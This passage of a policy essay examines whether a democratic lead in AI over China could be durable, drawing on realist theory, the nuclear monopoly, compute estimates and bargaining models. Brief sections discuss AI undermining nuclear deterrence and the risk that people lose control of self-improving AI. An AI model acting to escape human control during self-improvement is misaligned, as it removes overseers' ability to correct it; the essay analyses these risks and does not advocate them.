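Monteiro replied that a regional build-up did not end American dominance. To end it, China would have to be able to sustain military operations outside its own region, and until then the world would stay unipolar even if American forces left East Asia. This is consistent with his definitions. But if the United States and China go to war, it will most likely be over Taiwan, and his theory gives little reason to worry less about that.

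Amodei's plan would break both of Monteiro's conditions. Chip controls hold back part of a rival's economy, and "robust military superiority" might put the rival's nuclear weapons at risk. Monteiro's reassuring conclusions all depend on those weapons working. If the leading state could find and destroy them, or shoot down any left after a first strike, Russia and China would be in the position of minor powers, with a stronger motive to balance against it than they have had since 1991. Monteiro mentioned that new technology might one day make nuclear weapons obsolete, and Paul warned that working American missile defenses would compromise the Russian and Chinese deterrents.

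China and Russia would probably react to the threat of AI that could defeat their nuclear deterrents before anyone had proved it was possible. In 2002, the United States withdrew from the treaty that limited missile defenses. The system it then built could at best stop a handful of missiles, while Russia had well over a thousand warheads ready to launch. Yet in March 2018 Putin presented new weapons designed to get past American defenses, including a nuclear-powered cruise missile and a nuclear-armed underwater drone, and said they were Russia's answer to the withdrawal. Many analysts suspect that a similar fear is behind China's growing arsenal, though Beijing has not explained the buildup.

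### Soft balancing

By the early 2000s, realists were puzzled that no alliance had formed against the United States, which accounted for nearly half of the world's military spending. Paul's explanation was that the other major powers did not fear for their survival, because American democracy restrained Washington to some extent and the nuclear weapons that several of them owned restrained it more.

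He argued that they had turned to soft balancing, which means resisting a stronger state with diplomatic and economic tools, without an arms race or a formal alliance. The main example was the invasion of Iraq in 2003. France, Germany and Russia opposed it at the United Nations, so the United States went to war without the Security Council's approval and with far less help than in 1991. Robert Pape, in *Soft Balancing against the United States* (2005), warned that if the Bush administration kept up its aggressive unilateral policies, such resistance could become the basis for hard balancing, with armies and alliances.

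Brooks and Wohlforth replied that governments obstruct each other all the time for ordinary reasons. To show that a policy is balancing, one has to show that the government would not have adopted it if the United States had been less powerful. They compared balancing with four other explanations: economic interest, regional security, policy disagreements, and domestic politics.

Russia's arms sales to China, which looked like the strongest case for soft balancing, had a commercial motive. Russia's own army had almost stopped buying weapons, and only 10 percent of Russian defense companies received state orders in 2001, so exports kept the industry alive. Brooks and Wohlforth thought Russia would have been just as eager to sell if the United States had cut its military budget by two-thirds. The friendship treaty that Russia and China signed in 2001 contained no promise of mutual defense. Russia's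 nuclear cooperation with Iran followed a similar pattern. The Bushehr reactor was worth up to $1 billion to a struggling industry, and when more of Iran's secret nuclear work came to light in 2002 and 2003, Russia pressed Iran to accept stricter inspections.

On the evidence of 2005, they had the stronger argument. But the motive for a sale doesn't change what the weapons can do, and Russian ships and aircraft made China much more dangerous to American forces near Taiwan.

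Hard balancing did come, but not in the way Pape had feared. France and Germany, which opposed the Iraq war in 2003, never armed against the United States. China and Russia challenged it most openly after American troops had left Iraq in 2011 and Washington had become much warier of starting wars. The two have also grown closer, though they still have no mutual defense treaty. Their bombers have flown joint patrols since 2019, and Chinese electronics and machine tools have helped Russia keep producing weapons for the war in Ukraine.

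### How the forecasts turned out

Scholars disagree about whether American dominance has ended, and so about which forecasts from the 1990s were right. Stephen Brooks and William Wohlforth argued in *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023) that it has shrunk from "total" to "partial" unipolarity. They listed 13 kinds of equipment that let the United States control the open sea, the air and space, from nuclear submarines to heavy transport planes. China had less than a fifth of the American level in eight of them and more than a third in only two. American companies earned 53 percent of the profits in high-technology industries worldwide, and Chinese companies 6 percent. Their earlier article, *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-First Century*, had argued that turning wealth into military power is much harder than it used to be, and they thought China would need decades to close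 the remaining gaps. But they accepted that China had made the waters near its coast a fiercely contested zone.

In a reply titled *The End of the American Era*, Joshua Shifrinson objected that great powers have never had to be equals. Austria-Hungary was backward by the standards of 1914, and the Soviet Union never matched American technology, yet historians count both as great powers. A country needs enough good weapons to affect the leading power's decisions, and American officials already worried that they could not meet their commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at the same time. Brooks and Wohlforth answered that the distribution of resources is what counts, and that by this measure the world is still closer to having one great power than two.

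Jennifer Lind of Dartmouth College compared today's countries with the great powers of the past. The typical great power had an economy about 27 percent as large as the leading state's. China's is now about 65 percent as large as America's, even at market exchange rates. *Back to Bipolarity* (Lind, 2024) concluded that the world has two great powers, the United States and China, and that neither Russia nor India is one. Lind made the same case to a wider audience in *The Multipolar Mirage* (2025).

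Much of this dispute is about words, since nobody in it denies that the United States can fight in more places than China, or that China could inflict extremely heavy losses in a war near its own coast. Lind's standard seems more useful for judging Layne and Waltz, who had predicted only that new great powers would emerge.

By that standard, Christopher Layne's 1993 prediction that there would be several great powers by 2010 was about one-third right. China had the world's second-largest economy that year and was plausibly a great power, but no other country had become one. His explanation was also only partly right, since uneven growth mattered much more than fear of the United States. Brooks and Wohlforth noticed that Layne had elsewhere allowed up to 50 years for balancing, which would make him very hard to prove wrong.

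Kenneth Waltz had named China, Japan and Germany as likely great powers by 2013, but only China became one. He was right that the shift in power would happen in Asia. He also expected Japan to acquire nuclear weapons eventually, though he gave no date, and it still has none.

Charles Krauthammer's guess that an equal to the United States would appear in three or four decades, between about 2020 and 2030, has held up better than the others. China already equals the United States in total output by some measures, and matches it near Taiwan by others, but not in the rest of the world. Krauthammer was wrong that the main danger was American economic decline, since China rose without it.

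Wohlforth was right in 1999 to doubt that unipolarity would end quickly, but wrong to expect that no state would match the United States in any underlying element of power for many decades. China passed the United States in manufacturing output around 2010 and in total output at purchasing power parity a few years later. China also began its military challenge when the United States was still spending several times as much on its military, so the gap was not wide enough to deter it. Wohlforth's point about geography has held up better, since Japan, Australia, India and the Philippines all moved closer to the United States as China armed.

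Japan and Germany were rich enough in 1991 to become rivals of the United States, but they never tried. This is the most encouraging part of the record for Amodei, because it suggests that rich democracies may accept another democracy's dominance for a long time. But it's hard to know how much of their restraint came from shared values and how much from their need for American protection.

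## Could an AI lead last when the lead of the 1990s did not?

An AI lead could become very large for a while, but it probably wouldn't last on its own. The American lead of the 1990s shrank mainly because China's economy grew faster, and being ahead in 1991 did little to speed up America's growth. AI may be different because good systems help people build better ones, which could let a leader pull further ahead. But a rival that keeps working will reach the same level later, unless someone stops it.

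### Why a lead might feed itself

An AI company needs people to think of improvements, people to turn them into experiments, and chips to run the experiments on. If AI systems take over the thinking and the programming, the company with the best systems also has the best researchers, and the company with the most chips can run the most AI researchers. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that one generation of AI might be building the next on its own within one to two years. In November 2026, he thought AI couldn't do this yet but might be able to soon.

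He warned of a "runaway advantage" in reply to people who expect defenses to keep up with AI weapons. Drones can shoot down drones, and better software can keep out better hackers, but he thinks these defenses will need AI about as strong as the attacker's. If the leader's AI kept pulling away, nobody else could build such defenses.

Very few companies can make the best AI chips. American companies such as Nvidia design most of them, and TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan. TSMC depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML has ever built, as the AI Futures Project's *Why America Wins* explains. The Chinese chipmaker SMIC works without these machines, and its chips are slower and more often defective. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on competition with China, cites an analysis projecting that Huawei's AI chips will add 4 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's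 in 2026 and 2 percent as much in 2027.

Anthropic argues that a company with more compute can both train bigger models and run more experiments to find better training methods. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, likewise expected a self-reinforcing cycle that would widen the gap between the United States and China if technical trends held.

*Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?* (Parrack, 2026) estimates how much an advantage in compute speeds up AI research. The United States has about nine times as much AI compute as China, and one leading American company has about 3.5 times as much as a Chinese counterpart. Research doesn't speed up in proportion, partly because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones. Parrack estimates that 3.5 times the compute might make research about 1.9 times as fast. At that rate, the leader would do in one year what takes the follower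 almost two, and a lead of a few months would grow to more than a year in that time.

National totals may exaggerate the American advantage, though. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, from CSIS, another Washington think tank, argues that China needs only enough compute in one place for one company to match the best American models. CSIS thought China had enough chips to match the leading American training runs at the time, which used about 100,000. But if current trends continue, training a single model could require millions of chips by 2030, which would be much harder for China to supply.

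### What a one-year lead is worth

If a follower's AI improves along exactly the same path as the leader's, but one year later, how far ahead the leader is depends on the shape of that path. In this table, the units of capability are arbitrary and t is the time in years.

| How capability grows | Year | Leader | Follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doubles every six months, starting from 1 | 3 | 64 | 16 | 4 |
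| Rises by 1 a year, starting from 0 | 10 | 10 | 9 | 1.1 |
| Follows 1/(1 − t/5) | 3 | 2.5 | 1.7 | 1.5 |
| Follows 1/(1 − t/5) | 4 | 5 | 2.5 | 2 |
| Follows 1/(1 − t/5) | 4.8 | 25 | 4.2 | 6 |

With steady doubling, a one-year lead always leaves the leader four times as capable as the follower. With linear growth, the ratio shrinks toward 1, so the lead matters less over time. The third path is the closest to what people mean by recursive self-improvement, because growth speeds up as capability rises. On that path the ratio keeps widening, and the formula gives infinite capability at year 5.

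Real systems would hit some limit first, such as a shortage of chips or electricity. If the limit were 100, the leader would reach it just before year 5, when it would be 21 times ahead. A year later the follower would reach it too, and the ratio would be back to 1. The leader would have been more than six times ahead for only about 11 months.

On every path, the follower has what the leader had a year earlier. Even if the ratio stays at 4 forever, the leader might not have a lasting military advantage, because the follower may soon have all it needs to defend itself.

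To make its lead permanent, the leader would have to keep the follower from ever catching up. It could start by withholding chips, but Amodei wrote in a footnote in January that this could slow China by no more than a few years, since China would eventually build its own. After that, the leader would have to find and limit every large data center in China and in any country that might rent computers to it, and keep its own methods from leaking. China might agree to inspections. If it refused, the leader would have to sabotage China's computers or threaten war against a nuclear power, and do the same to any other country that later became rich enough to try to catch up.

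### Whether AI could keep an order in place

If a leader did get that far, AI might help it stay there. Lukas Finnveden, Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argued in *Artificial General Intelligence and Lock-In* (2022) that AI could allow an institution to pursue the same goals for millions of years, and perhaps far longer.

Institutions usually change because the people in them die, change their minds or disobey, and because their successors read the old rules differently. AI systems could avoid most of this. An institution could store exact copies of an AI system in many places and correct any errors in them, so the system would be unchanged even after ten thousand years. If something happened that the founders hadn't foreseen, the institution could ask a copy of the original system what the rules implied. It could also replace soldiers, police and officials with thoroughly tested AI systems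 that wouldn't join a coup.

This requires AI systems that reliably pursue the goals people give them, which nobody yet knows how to guarantee. The institution must also be strong enough that no outside power can defeat it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman imagined that most of the world's economic and military powers might agree to set it up and give it the means to defend itself. So they explain how a dominant coalition could stay dominant, but not how one that is only a year ahead could become dominant.

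Lock-in would also work for almost any set of values. An autocracy could use it, and might have fewer reservations, because a democracy is supposed to let each generation change its mind. A democratic coalition that locked in its own power would have to leave its members' voters free to choose different governments and policies, and that freedom is harder to preserve than one ruler's wishes.

### How large the lead is now

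People who estimate the gap between American and Chinese AI measure different things. Epoch AI, a research group, combines many tests into one index and measures how long Chinese models took to reach each level that American models had reached. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), on the website ChinaTechNews, reports a performance comparison by Bloomberg Intelligence, and China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) gives a later figure of the same kind. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, examines how export controls and a crackdown on copying could affect Chinese companies. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) compares the two countries' total compute.

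| Estimate | Date | American lead |
|---|---|---|
| RAND | May 2025 | 77% of compute, against China's 12% |
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | January 2026 | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Anthropic | May 2026 | At least several months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | June 2026 | 6% in performance |
| China Daily | October 2026 | About 3% in performance |
| Parrack | October 2026 | A few months in research, 9 to 1 in compute |
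| Ahmed, a possible future gap | November 2026 | Up to 9 months |
| Lead that Anthropic wants by 2028 | | 12 to 24 months |

The percentages are the least useful figures here. A 3 percent gap can be trivial or very important, depending on whether the questions that only one model gets right are hard. Public rankings also tend to leave out models that companies share with only a few customers, as Anthropic did with Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. Some of these sources have an interest in the answer. China Daily belongs to the Chinese state, while Anthropic competes with Chinese companies and has lobbied for years for the export controls it credits for the American lead.

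Still, most of the estimates given in months are well under a year, and Anthropic's target is roughly two to three times Epoch AI's average. In the example where capability doubles every six months, a seven-month lead makes the leader about 2.2 times as capable, and a 24-month lead makes it 16 times as capable.

Anthropic described two ways the world might look in 2028. In the first, which it hopes for, the United States has stopped chip smuggling, cut off Chinese companies' access to American chips in other countries, and made it much harder to copy American models. American AI is 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing. Most of the world runs on American systems, and the United States has more influence over China on trade and AI safety. In the second, American policy has stayed the same or become looser, and Chinese models are only a few months behind. China makes up for slightly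 weaker models by adopting them faster in its economy and army, and by selling cheap systems to poorer countries.

The paper describes locking in a lead, but the lead isn't permanent even in its hopeful scenario. In that scenario, American companies release a major new model in 2028, and China gets a similar one in 2029 or 2030. Anthropic also expects an ongoing contest with no finish line. It wants democracies to use the extra time to set the rules for AI, which could matter for much longer than the lead. But rules that China dislikes would last only until China could ignore them.

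### How followers keep up

Chinese companies have stayed close to American ones with far less compute, partly by learning from American models. In distillation, a company sends a stronger model many questions and trains its own model on the answers. This costs much less than developing the same abilities from scratch. Anthropic accuses Chinese companies of opening thousands of fraudulent accounts to do this on a large scale. Chinese companies have also smuggled chips. According to a report that Anthropic cites, Alibaba and ByteDance were training their main models on restricted American chips in Southeast Asian data centers, which export controls did not then cover.

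tilmanr and Schaeffer (2026), in *"How many months are Chinese models behind" is the wrong question*, separate what China can do with its own chips, data and people from what it gets from American companies. This bears on how long a lead could last. A company that depends on copying has trouble overtaking the company it copies, but it also doesn't fall far behind, because every advance by the leader gives it something new to copy. Distillation would then tend to keep the gap at a few months, as long as the leader sells its best models to the public.

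The leader could keep its models to itself, but it would lose a lot of revenue, and Amodei's coalition would have much less to offer countries for joining. The coalition could share medicines and other products of AI without sharing the models that produced them, but this would make its members much more dependent on the few countries that had the models.

Open weights are harder to deal with. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and anyone who has them can run the model, change it and remove its safeguards. Once a company publishes them, it can't take them back. Chinese companies have published many of their strongest models, though Anthropic thinks they are now moving away from this. A government that wanted a permanent lead would have to prevent such releases everywhere, including by companies in friendly countries.

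Spies could also steal the weights of American models. Parrack warns that China could erase much of the American lead overnight this way, and that AI companies aren't on course to protect themselves against a foreign government. A stolen model still needs chips to run on, so theft would reduce the American lead in models much more than the lead in compute.

Holding back one Chinese company wouldn't be enough either. Gul (2026), in *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab*, counts three American companies at the frontier and dozens of strong Chinese ones that take turns in the lead. Having so many companies spreads China's chips thinly, but it also means a method that works at one soon turns up at others.

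China has a large advantage in manufacturing, which was also the basis of its rise after 1991. In 2024 Chinese factories installed about 295,000 industrial robots, more than half of the world's total, while American factories installed about 34,000, according to the International Federation of Robotics. According to Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China*, Chinese policymakers aim to spread AI through industry, health care and government rather than to build AGI. The Stimson Center's *America is Running the Wrong AI Race* suggests China may already be years ahead at this. If most of the gains from AI come from using it in factories, a country with slightly worse models and many more factories could gain more than the country with the best models. China's manufacturing advantage would matter less if the best models could design and run new factories quickly, which would let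 the United States catch up.

### The American nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent for a lead in a decisive technology is the American monopoly on atomic bombs, which lasted four years. The United States dropped two on Japan in August 1945, and the Soviet Union tested its first on August 29, 1949.

American officials disagreed about how long the nuclear monopoly would last. Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the scientists who oversaw the wartime project, warned in September 1944 that another country could catch up in three or four years. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, thought the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, partly because he had worked with Britain to buy up the best uranium ores then known, much as the United States now tries to control the supply of chips. But Soviet geologists found poorer ores in Central Asia, and the Soviet Union mined more in eastern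 Germany and Czechoslovakia. Spies also gave Soviet scientists a detailed description of the American bomb, which the scientists copied. In July 1949, the Central Intelligence Agency thought the most likely date for a Soviet bomb was the middle of 1953, but the Soviet Union tested one eight weeks later.

The monopoly also gave the United States less influence than one might expect. Communists took over Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and in June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. President Harry Truman sent B-29 bombers to Britain, but those planes couldn't carry atomic bombs, and the United States had only about 50 of them. The monopoly may well have discouraged a Soviet attack on Western Europe, but it didn't make Stalin accept American terms.

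The United States did offer a bargain, the Baruch Plan of 1946. An international authority would have controlled all dangerous nuclear work, and the United States would have given up its bombs once the system was running. The Soviet government wanted the American bombs destroyed first. This was a commitment problem, since the Soviet Union would have had to stop its own program and trust the only country with the bomb to disarm later. The United States also had the means to stop its rival from catching up, and a few Americans proposed attacking before the Soviet Union had a bomb, but Truman rejected the idea.

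The United States was also first to test a hydrogen bomb, in November 1952, and the Soviet Union tested a comparable design three years later. The American lead in the number of weapons lasted longer. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States had more than 25,000 nuclear weapons and the Soviet Union about 3,300, a ratio of nearly eight to one, which is close to the American advantage in AI compute today. Despite his larger arsenal, President John F. Kennedy avoided an attack because even a few Soviet missiles could have destroyed American cities.

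AI differs from the bomb in ways that support both sides of the argument. AI systems may design better AI, so the leader could gain more from a four-year lead than the United States did with the bomb. A country can also nearly always find a use for more AI workers, whereas a second bomb on the same city adds little. On the other hand, an AI system can be copied onto a hard drive, while the Soviet Union had to build an entire industry to make a bomb even after its spies had delivered the design.

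### From better models to military superiority

*The Free World Must Prevail*, a 2024 essay from former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness*, predicted that AI far smarter than people would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only to nuclear weapons. Amodei's strategy also needs an advantage like this, because the threat it relies on is military superiority rather than better software.

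Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, asks what a country is supposed to lead in. The United States might have the model that solves the hardest mathematics problems, while China has AI in more factories, vehicles and hospitals. Bauschard thinks a lead matters only if it changes what one side can do to the other, is too large for countermeasures to offset, and works at scale outside the laboratory. To use AI-guided drones in war, a country also needs minerals, factories, trained units and transport to the battlefield, and China is very strong in several of these.

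Anthropic expects a much faster effect, arguing that a government can put a new model to use within weeks if the model is better at coordinating drone swarms or finding flaws in software. This is most convincing for hacking, where the model itself does the work and nobody has to build anything. With access to Claude Mythos Preview, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. An attacker could do a lot of damage if it had such a model and its opponents did not. But a defender can repair many of the flaws before the other side gets a similar model, so this advantage may end before the lead in AI does.

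For weapons, the Gulf War suggests a slower process. The United States had spent more than a decade building the aircraft and missiles it used, and its troops' training also mattered. Powerful AI could shorten the design work a great deal and the construction somewhat, but a lead of 12 to 24 months would have to be long enough for design, construction and training the people who use the weapons.

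### Could AI defeat nuclear weapons?

Superiority over China or Russia would mean much less if they could still destroy American cities. Both countries have a second-strike capability, meaning they could retaliate with nuclear weapons after a first strike.

Amodei wrote in January that he was "not totally sure" nuclear deterrence would hold against a country of geniuses in a datacenter. He suggested that powerful AI might find submarines for an attacker to destroy, manipulate the people who operate nuclear weapons, or hack the satellites that detect launches. He also thought an attacker might conquer a country without there being a clear moment when a nuclear response made sense, or might attack with a drone swarm and bet that its victim wouldn't dare to use nuclear weapons. He had a Chinese attack on democracies in mind, but if these methods would work against the United States, a coalition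 with better AI could also use them against China.

In August 2025, Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani examined these possibilities in the *Foreign Affairs* article "The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?" They doubted that AI would soon let any country disarm a major nuclear power. One difficulty is that a first strike would have to destroy almost every warhead, since even an attack that destroyed 99 percent of China's 600-odd warheads would leave about six.

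Submarines are the hardest weapons to find. Light and radio waves fade quickly in seawater, so navies mostly listen, and a quiet submarine can be inaudible from a few miles away. AI can pick out faint signals from heavy noise, but only if enough sensors are in the right places to record them. A navy would have to spread those sensors over vast areas of ocean, and the other side could destroy or deceive some of them. China has only about six missile submarines, and they are noisier than Russia's, so they are probably more vulnerable. China also has missiles on trucks and in hundreds of new silos. AI could track the trucks in satellite images better than people can, though tunnels, decoys and bad weather would still make tracking difficult.

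An attack on command systems could in theory disable every weapon at once, and AI might find a vulnerability that nobody has noticed. But nuclear forces have backup links that don't depend on the internet, and Russia's Perimeter system is meant to pass on a launch order if the leadership is dead. The attacker also couldn't rehearse, so it would have to trust that secret access, perhaps gained years before, would work everywhere on the first attempt. Blinding another country's warning satellites could also convince its leaders that an attack had begun and provoke the launch the attacker wanted to prevent.

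Of these obstacles, only the behavior of light and radio in water is a law of nature, and even that might not rule out other ways of finding a submarine. Much better AI than today's might therefore overcome them. But a leader would need to be nearly certain of success, because a president told that the odds of complete success were 95 percent would still face a 1 in 20 chance of losing several cities. A follower a year or two behind could also use its own AI to hide its weapons and protect its networks.

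Doubts about the nuclear deterrent could be dangerous even if it still works. Amodei notes in a footnote that if countries disagree about how well nuclear weapons deter in the age of AI, a conflict between them may become less stable. China and Russia could build more weapons, as Monteiro's theory predicts, or put the ones they have on higher alert. Bauschard adds that China could see a large American lead as a reason to move against Taiwan, or sabotage American AI projects, before the lead became durable.

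### Spending the lead on safety

Amodei also wants democracies to use their lead to build powerful AI more carefully. In January he described the lead as a buffer they could "spend" this way while still beating the autocracies. *We Must Pace the Frontier*, his September essay, argues that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong. According to Bauschard, the essay says democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, because otherwise Chinese projects could overtake them.

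Democracies can divide their lead over China between safety and superiority, but they can't use the same month for both. If American companies work at half speed for a year while Chinese companies continue at full speed, the Americans lose six months, which is most of the lead that Epoch AI measured. The extra year or two that Amodei wants is longer than the present lead and about equal to the whole 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes to have by 2028. Democracies that used all of that time for safety would have safer systems but no superiority, because they would reach powerful AI at about the same time as China.

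Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, thinks the safety work needs far more time than this. Lifland's group, the AI Futures Project, believes that making the risk very small would require many years of slowdown, and that the American lead is far too short to allow it. The group modeled one of Amodei's proposals from November, a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to improve later ones, and estimated that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. Anthropic has begun with a voluntary wait of 14 days, which would delay it by about two weeks if the company kept to that wait throughout. These estimates are very uncertain, but they suggest that the steps taken so far use up little of the lead because they don't slow AI down much.

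Several people have argued that slowing down for a month needn't shorten the lead by a month. Parrack thinks the real American advantage is in compute, and a company keeps its chips when it slows its research. If China put half of its compute into research, the United States could match that amount and still have about 17 times as much compute left as China for other uses, including defense. Parrack also points out that accidents cause delays. OpenAI lost weeks to months in 2026 to failed training runs, forced pauses and a canceled release, so a steadier pace might not be slower overall.

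*America First*, an essay on Substack, suggests that slower American progress might also slow Chinese companies, since they rely on American models. It presents this as speculation. The idea is plausible as long as most of China's progress comes from copying, and tilmanr and Schaeffer treat whether it does as the main thing to find out before American companies slow down. But a Chinese company that could no longer copy would have a strong reason to improve its own research, much as the Soviet Union developed its own uranium supply when it couldn't buy any.

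*On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarizes Amodei's own answer in November as being that the United States has other ways to restrain China and is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions. The main way is to tighten chip controls, which would slow China while the democracies slow themselves. This would preserve their lead for as long as the controls work, which Amodei estimates is a few years.

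Slowing down would also limit the size of the lead. In the example where growth speeds up, the leader is only twice as capable in year 4 and gains nearly all of its superiority in the following twelve months. During those months, AI would also be building its successors with the least human supervision, and people would be most likely to lose control of it. Democracies that obeyed Amodei's proposed speed limit would give up the one period in which they might have been 6 or 20 times ahead.

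An agreement that also bound China would let both countries slow down without either gaining an advantage. In July 2026, according to IFP, an American think tank, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies asked the American government to build the capacity to pace automated AI research through international coordination. But Amodei wants to negotiate with China about pacing while keeping it short of chips. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that Xiang Ligang, a Chinese technology commentator, called this hostile. In *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, Salib (2026) favors pressuring China to reach an agreement, but expects it to refuse any deal that would leave it permanently in second place.

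## Would autocracies take the offer, and would they then become democracies?

Small autocracies might well accept an offer of AI benefits, but China and Russia have strong reasons to refuse one that would leave them much weaker. A ruler who accepted could also remain an autocrat for a long time. Growth and uncensored information have helped democracy in some places, but neither has reliably removed a government determined to stay in power, and AI gives such governments better ways to control people.

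### Why a rival might turn down a good deal

Wars and arms races are expensive, so two rivals could usually both do better by settling on roughly the outcome they expect, without fighting or racing to arm. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, asked why sensible governments still fail to agree. One reason is that each side bluffs about how strong it is or how much it cares. The other, called the commitment problem, is that the side that will be stronger later can't credibly promise to hold back, because no court can make a powerful country keep its word.

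Suppose a leader and a follower are dividing a prize worth 100 a year for ten years. The follower can secure 40 a year by competing, but it has to spend 100 at the start, which leaves it with 300 in all. If it stops competing, it grows weaker and can extract only 10 a year from the leader from the second year on. Even if the leader offered it the whole prize in the first year, the follower would end up with only 100 + 90 = 190, so it would refuse.

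This leaves both sides worse off. If competing also takes 100 from the leader, the leader ends up with 500, whereas a steady 55 to 45 split would have given the leader 550 and the follower 450. But nobody can make the leader keep to that split in year five, when the follower can only compel it to give up 10 rather than 45.

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, found that several kinds of bargain fail when one side's power would grow by more than the two sides save by not fighting. In the example, the leader can secure 500 while the follower competes, but 810 over the last nine years once the follower has stopped. The leader's gain of 310 is more than the 200 the deal saves, so the deal breaks down.

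Amodei's answer would be that cooperation makes the prize much bigger. The table shows what the follower gets in each case.

| What the follower does | Year 1 | Each later year | Cost | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competes | 40 | 40 | 100 | 300 |
| Accepts, and the prize stays the same | 100 | 10 | 0 | 190 |
| Accepts, and cooperation makes the prize ten times larger | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1,900 |
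| Competes, and its own AI makes the prize ten times larger | 400 | 400 | 100 | 3,900 |

If the prize grows tenfold only when the follower cooperates, accepting is far better than competing, and growth of about 60 percent would be enough to make it better. A country with no AI industry is roughly in this position, since it can get the new medicines and growth only from the coalition. But if the follower can build powerful AI itself, the prize grows whether or not it cooperates, and it again does better by competing. China is probably closer to the second case. Its models are only months behind the American ones, so it could expect to develop most of the same medicines on its own before long. The offer is therefore weakest for China, the country it matters most to win over, unless chip controls first put it much further behind.

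Even a follower that would get 1,900 by accepting will accept only if it cares more about wealth than about relative power, because the leader would get the other 8,100 and could spend some of it on weapons. Fearon argued that a declining state often fears the peace it will have to accept later more than it fears an attack. In 1914, German leaders worried about Russia's growing army. Russia might have liked to promise restraint in the Balkans, but Germany couldn't have relied on that promise, because a stronger Russia would have had good reason to push harder there. In 1939, Stalin demanded some tiny islands from Finland to protect Leningrad. The Finns refused, partly because they expected him to use the islands to press for more, and they fought a destructive war instead. Chips and data centers are a bit like those islands, since a country that gives them up will be weaker in every later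 negotiation.

A deal can also be good for a country and bad for its ruler. In one of Powell's models, a country has two factions, and the one in power decides whether to settle or fight. It may turn down a settlement that would make the whole country richer if fighting and winning would improve its chances of staying in power. Suppose a ruler is sure to keep power by competing and would lose everything if overthrown. He should then prefer the 300 from competing to the 1,900 from the deal if he thinks he has less than about a 16 percent chance of staying in power under the deal.

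Corr thought that autocrats might lift censorship in return for the enormous humanitarian benefits of AI. A ruler who thinks censorship keeps him in office seems unlikely to do so. Amodei also made the offer harder to trust when he wrote in January 2026 that democracies should use their intelligence services to "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside." He was writing about autocracies in general, and a ruler in Beijing would want to know whether these operations would stop once he accepted the offer.

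The coalition could make its promises more believable by limiting its own strength. Fearon noted that European states in earlier centuries sometimes let their rivals make matching gains when they took territory, so that nobody had a reason to attack them first. Powell's work also suggests moving in small steps, because the two sides can keep bargaining if each concession shifts power only slightly, whereas a sudden large shift is likely to end the talks. A coalition could therefore ask China to slow down in stages, deliver benefits at each stage, and let it keep a large share of its computing power and a secure nuclear arsenal. But the coalition would then have much less of the military superiority that Amodei wanted. AI that improves itself could also cause a sudden shift in power that ruins a gradual deal.

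A rival that sees such a jump coming might attack to prevent it. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, a post on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's theory to AI and concludes that there is a significant risk of war before one state develops superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability. According to *Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, on the blog Political Violence at a Glance, Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro argue that war requires uncertainty about what the other side is doing, because if everyone could see a military buildup from the start, the threat of attack would deter it. There would be plenty of uncertainty about AI, since satellites can detect data centers under construction but not a better training method.

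### Atoms for Peace

Amodei compares his offer to Atoms for Peace, a program under which the United States gave other countries reactors, training and fuel. Washington had previously kept most of this technology secret, and Good Energy Collective's *State of Play* explains that the program led to a change in American law to allow sharing. The United States hoped to win friends and discourage them from building nuclear weapons.

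Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, found that this kind of help tended to do the opposite. He collected more than 2,000 agreements on civilian nuclear cooperation that pairs of countries signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help, even training for their scientists, were more likely to start a weapons program and to build a bomb, especially if they faced a military threat. India, for example, made the plutonium for its first nuclear test in 1974 in a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use.

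Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, looked only at power reactors and found no such danger. By his count, 28 countries ran or were building power reactors at some point between 1945 and 2009 and never pursued nuclear weapons. He also calculated how likely a country was to start a weapons program in any given year from 1954 to 2000:

| | With power reactors | Without |
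|---|---|---|
| Counting only reactors in operation | 0.17% | 0.25% |
| Also counting reactors under construction | 0.51% | 0.20% |

The two rows show opposite patterns, and when Miller controlled for things like income and military threats, he found no clear effect in any of his nine statistical models. But few countries have ever started weapons programs, so his tests could easily miss a real effect. The 0.17 percent comes from one country, Argentina, and scholars disagree about whether it wanted a bomb.

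Fuhrmann and Miller can both be right because they measured different things. More than 20 countries in Fuhrmann's data signed agreements on nuclear power but never began to build a power reactor. They may have gained useful knowledge without becoming dependent on foreign suppliers. Miller thinks this dependence restrains countries that do build reactors. Foreign companies and inspectors visit regularly, which makes a secret weapons program easier to discover, and most reactors run on enriched uranium that only a few countries sell. In *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons*, Miller (2017) names the threat of American sanctions as an important reason why Japan, South Korea, Sweden and Taiwan have no nuclear weapons.

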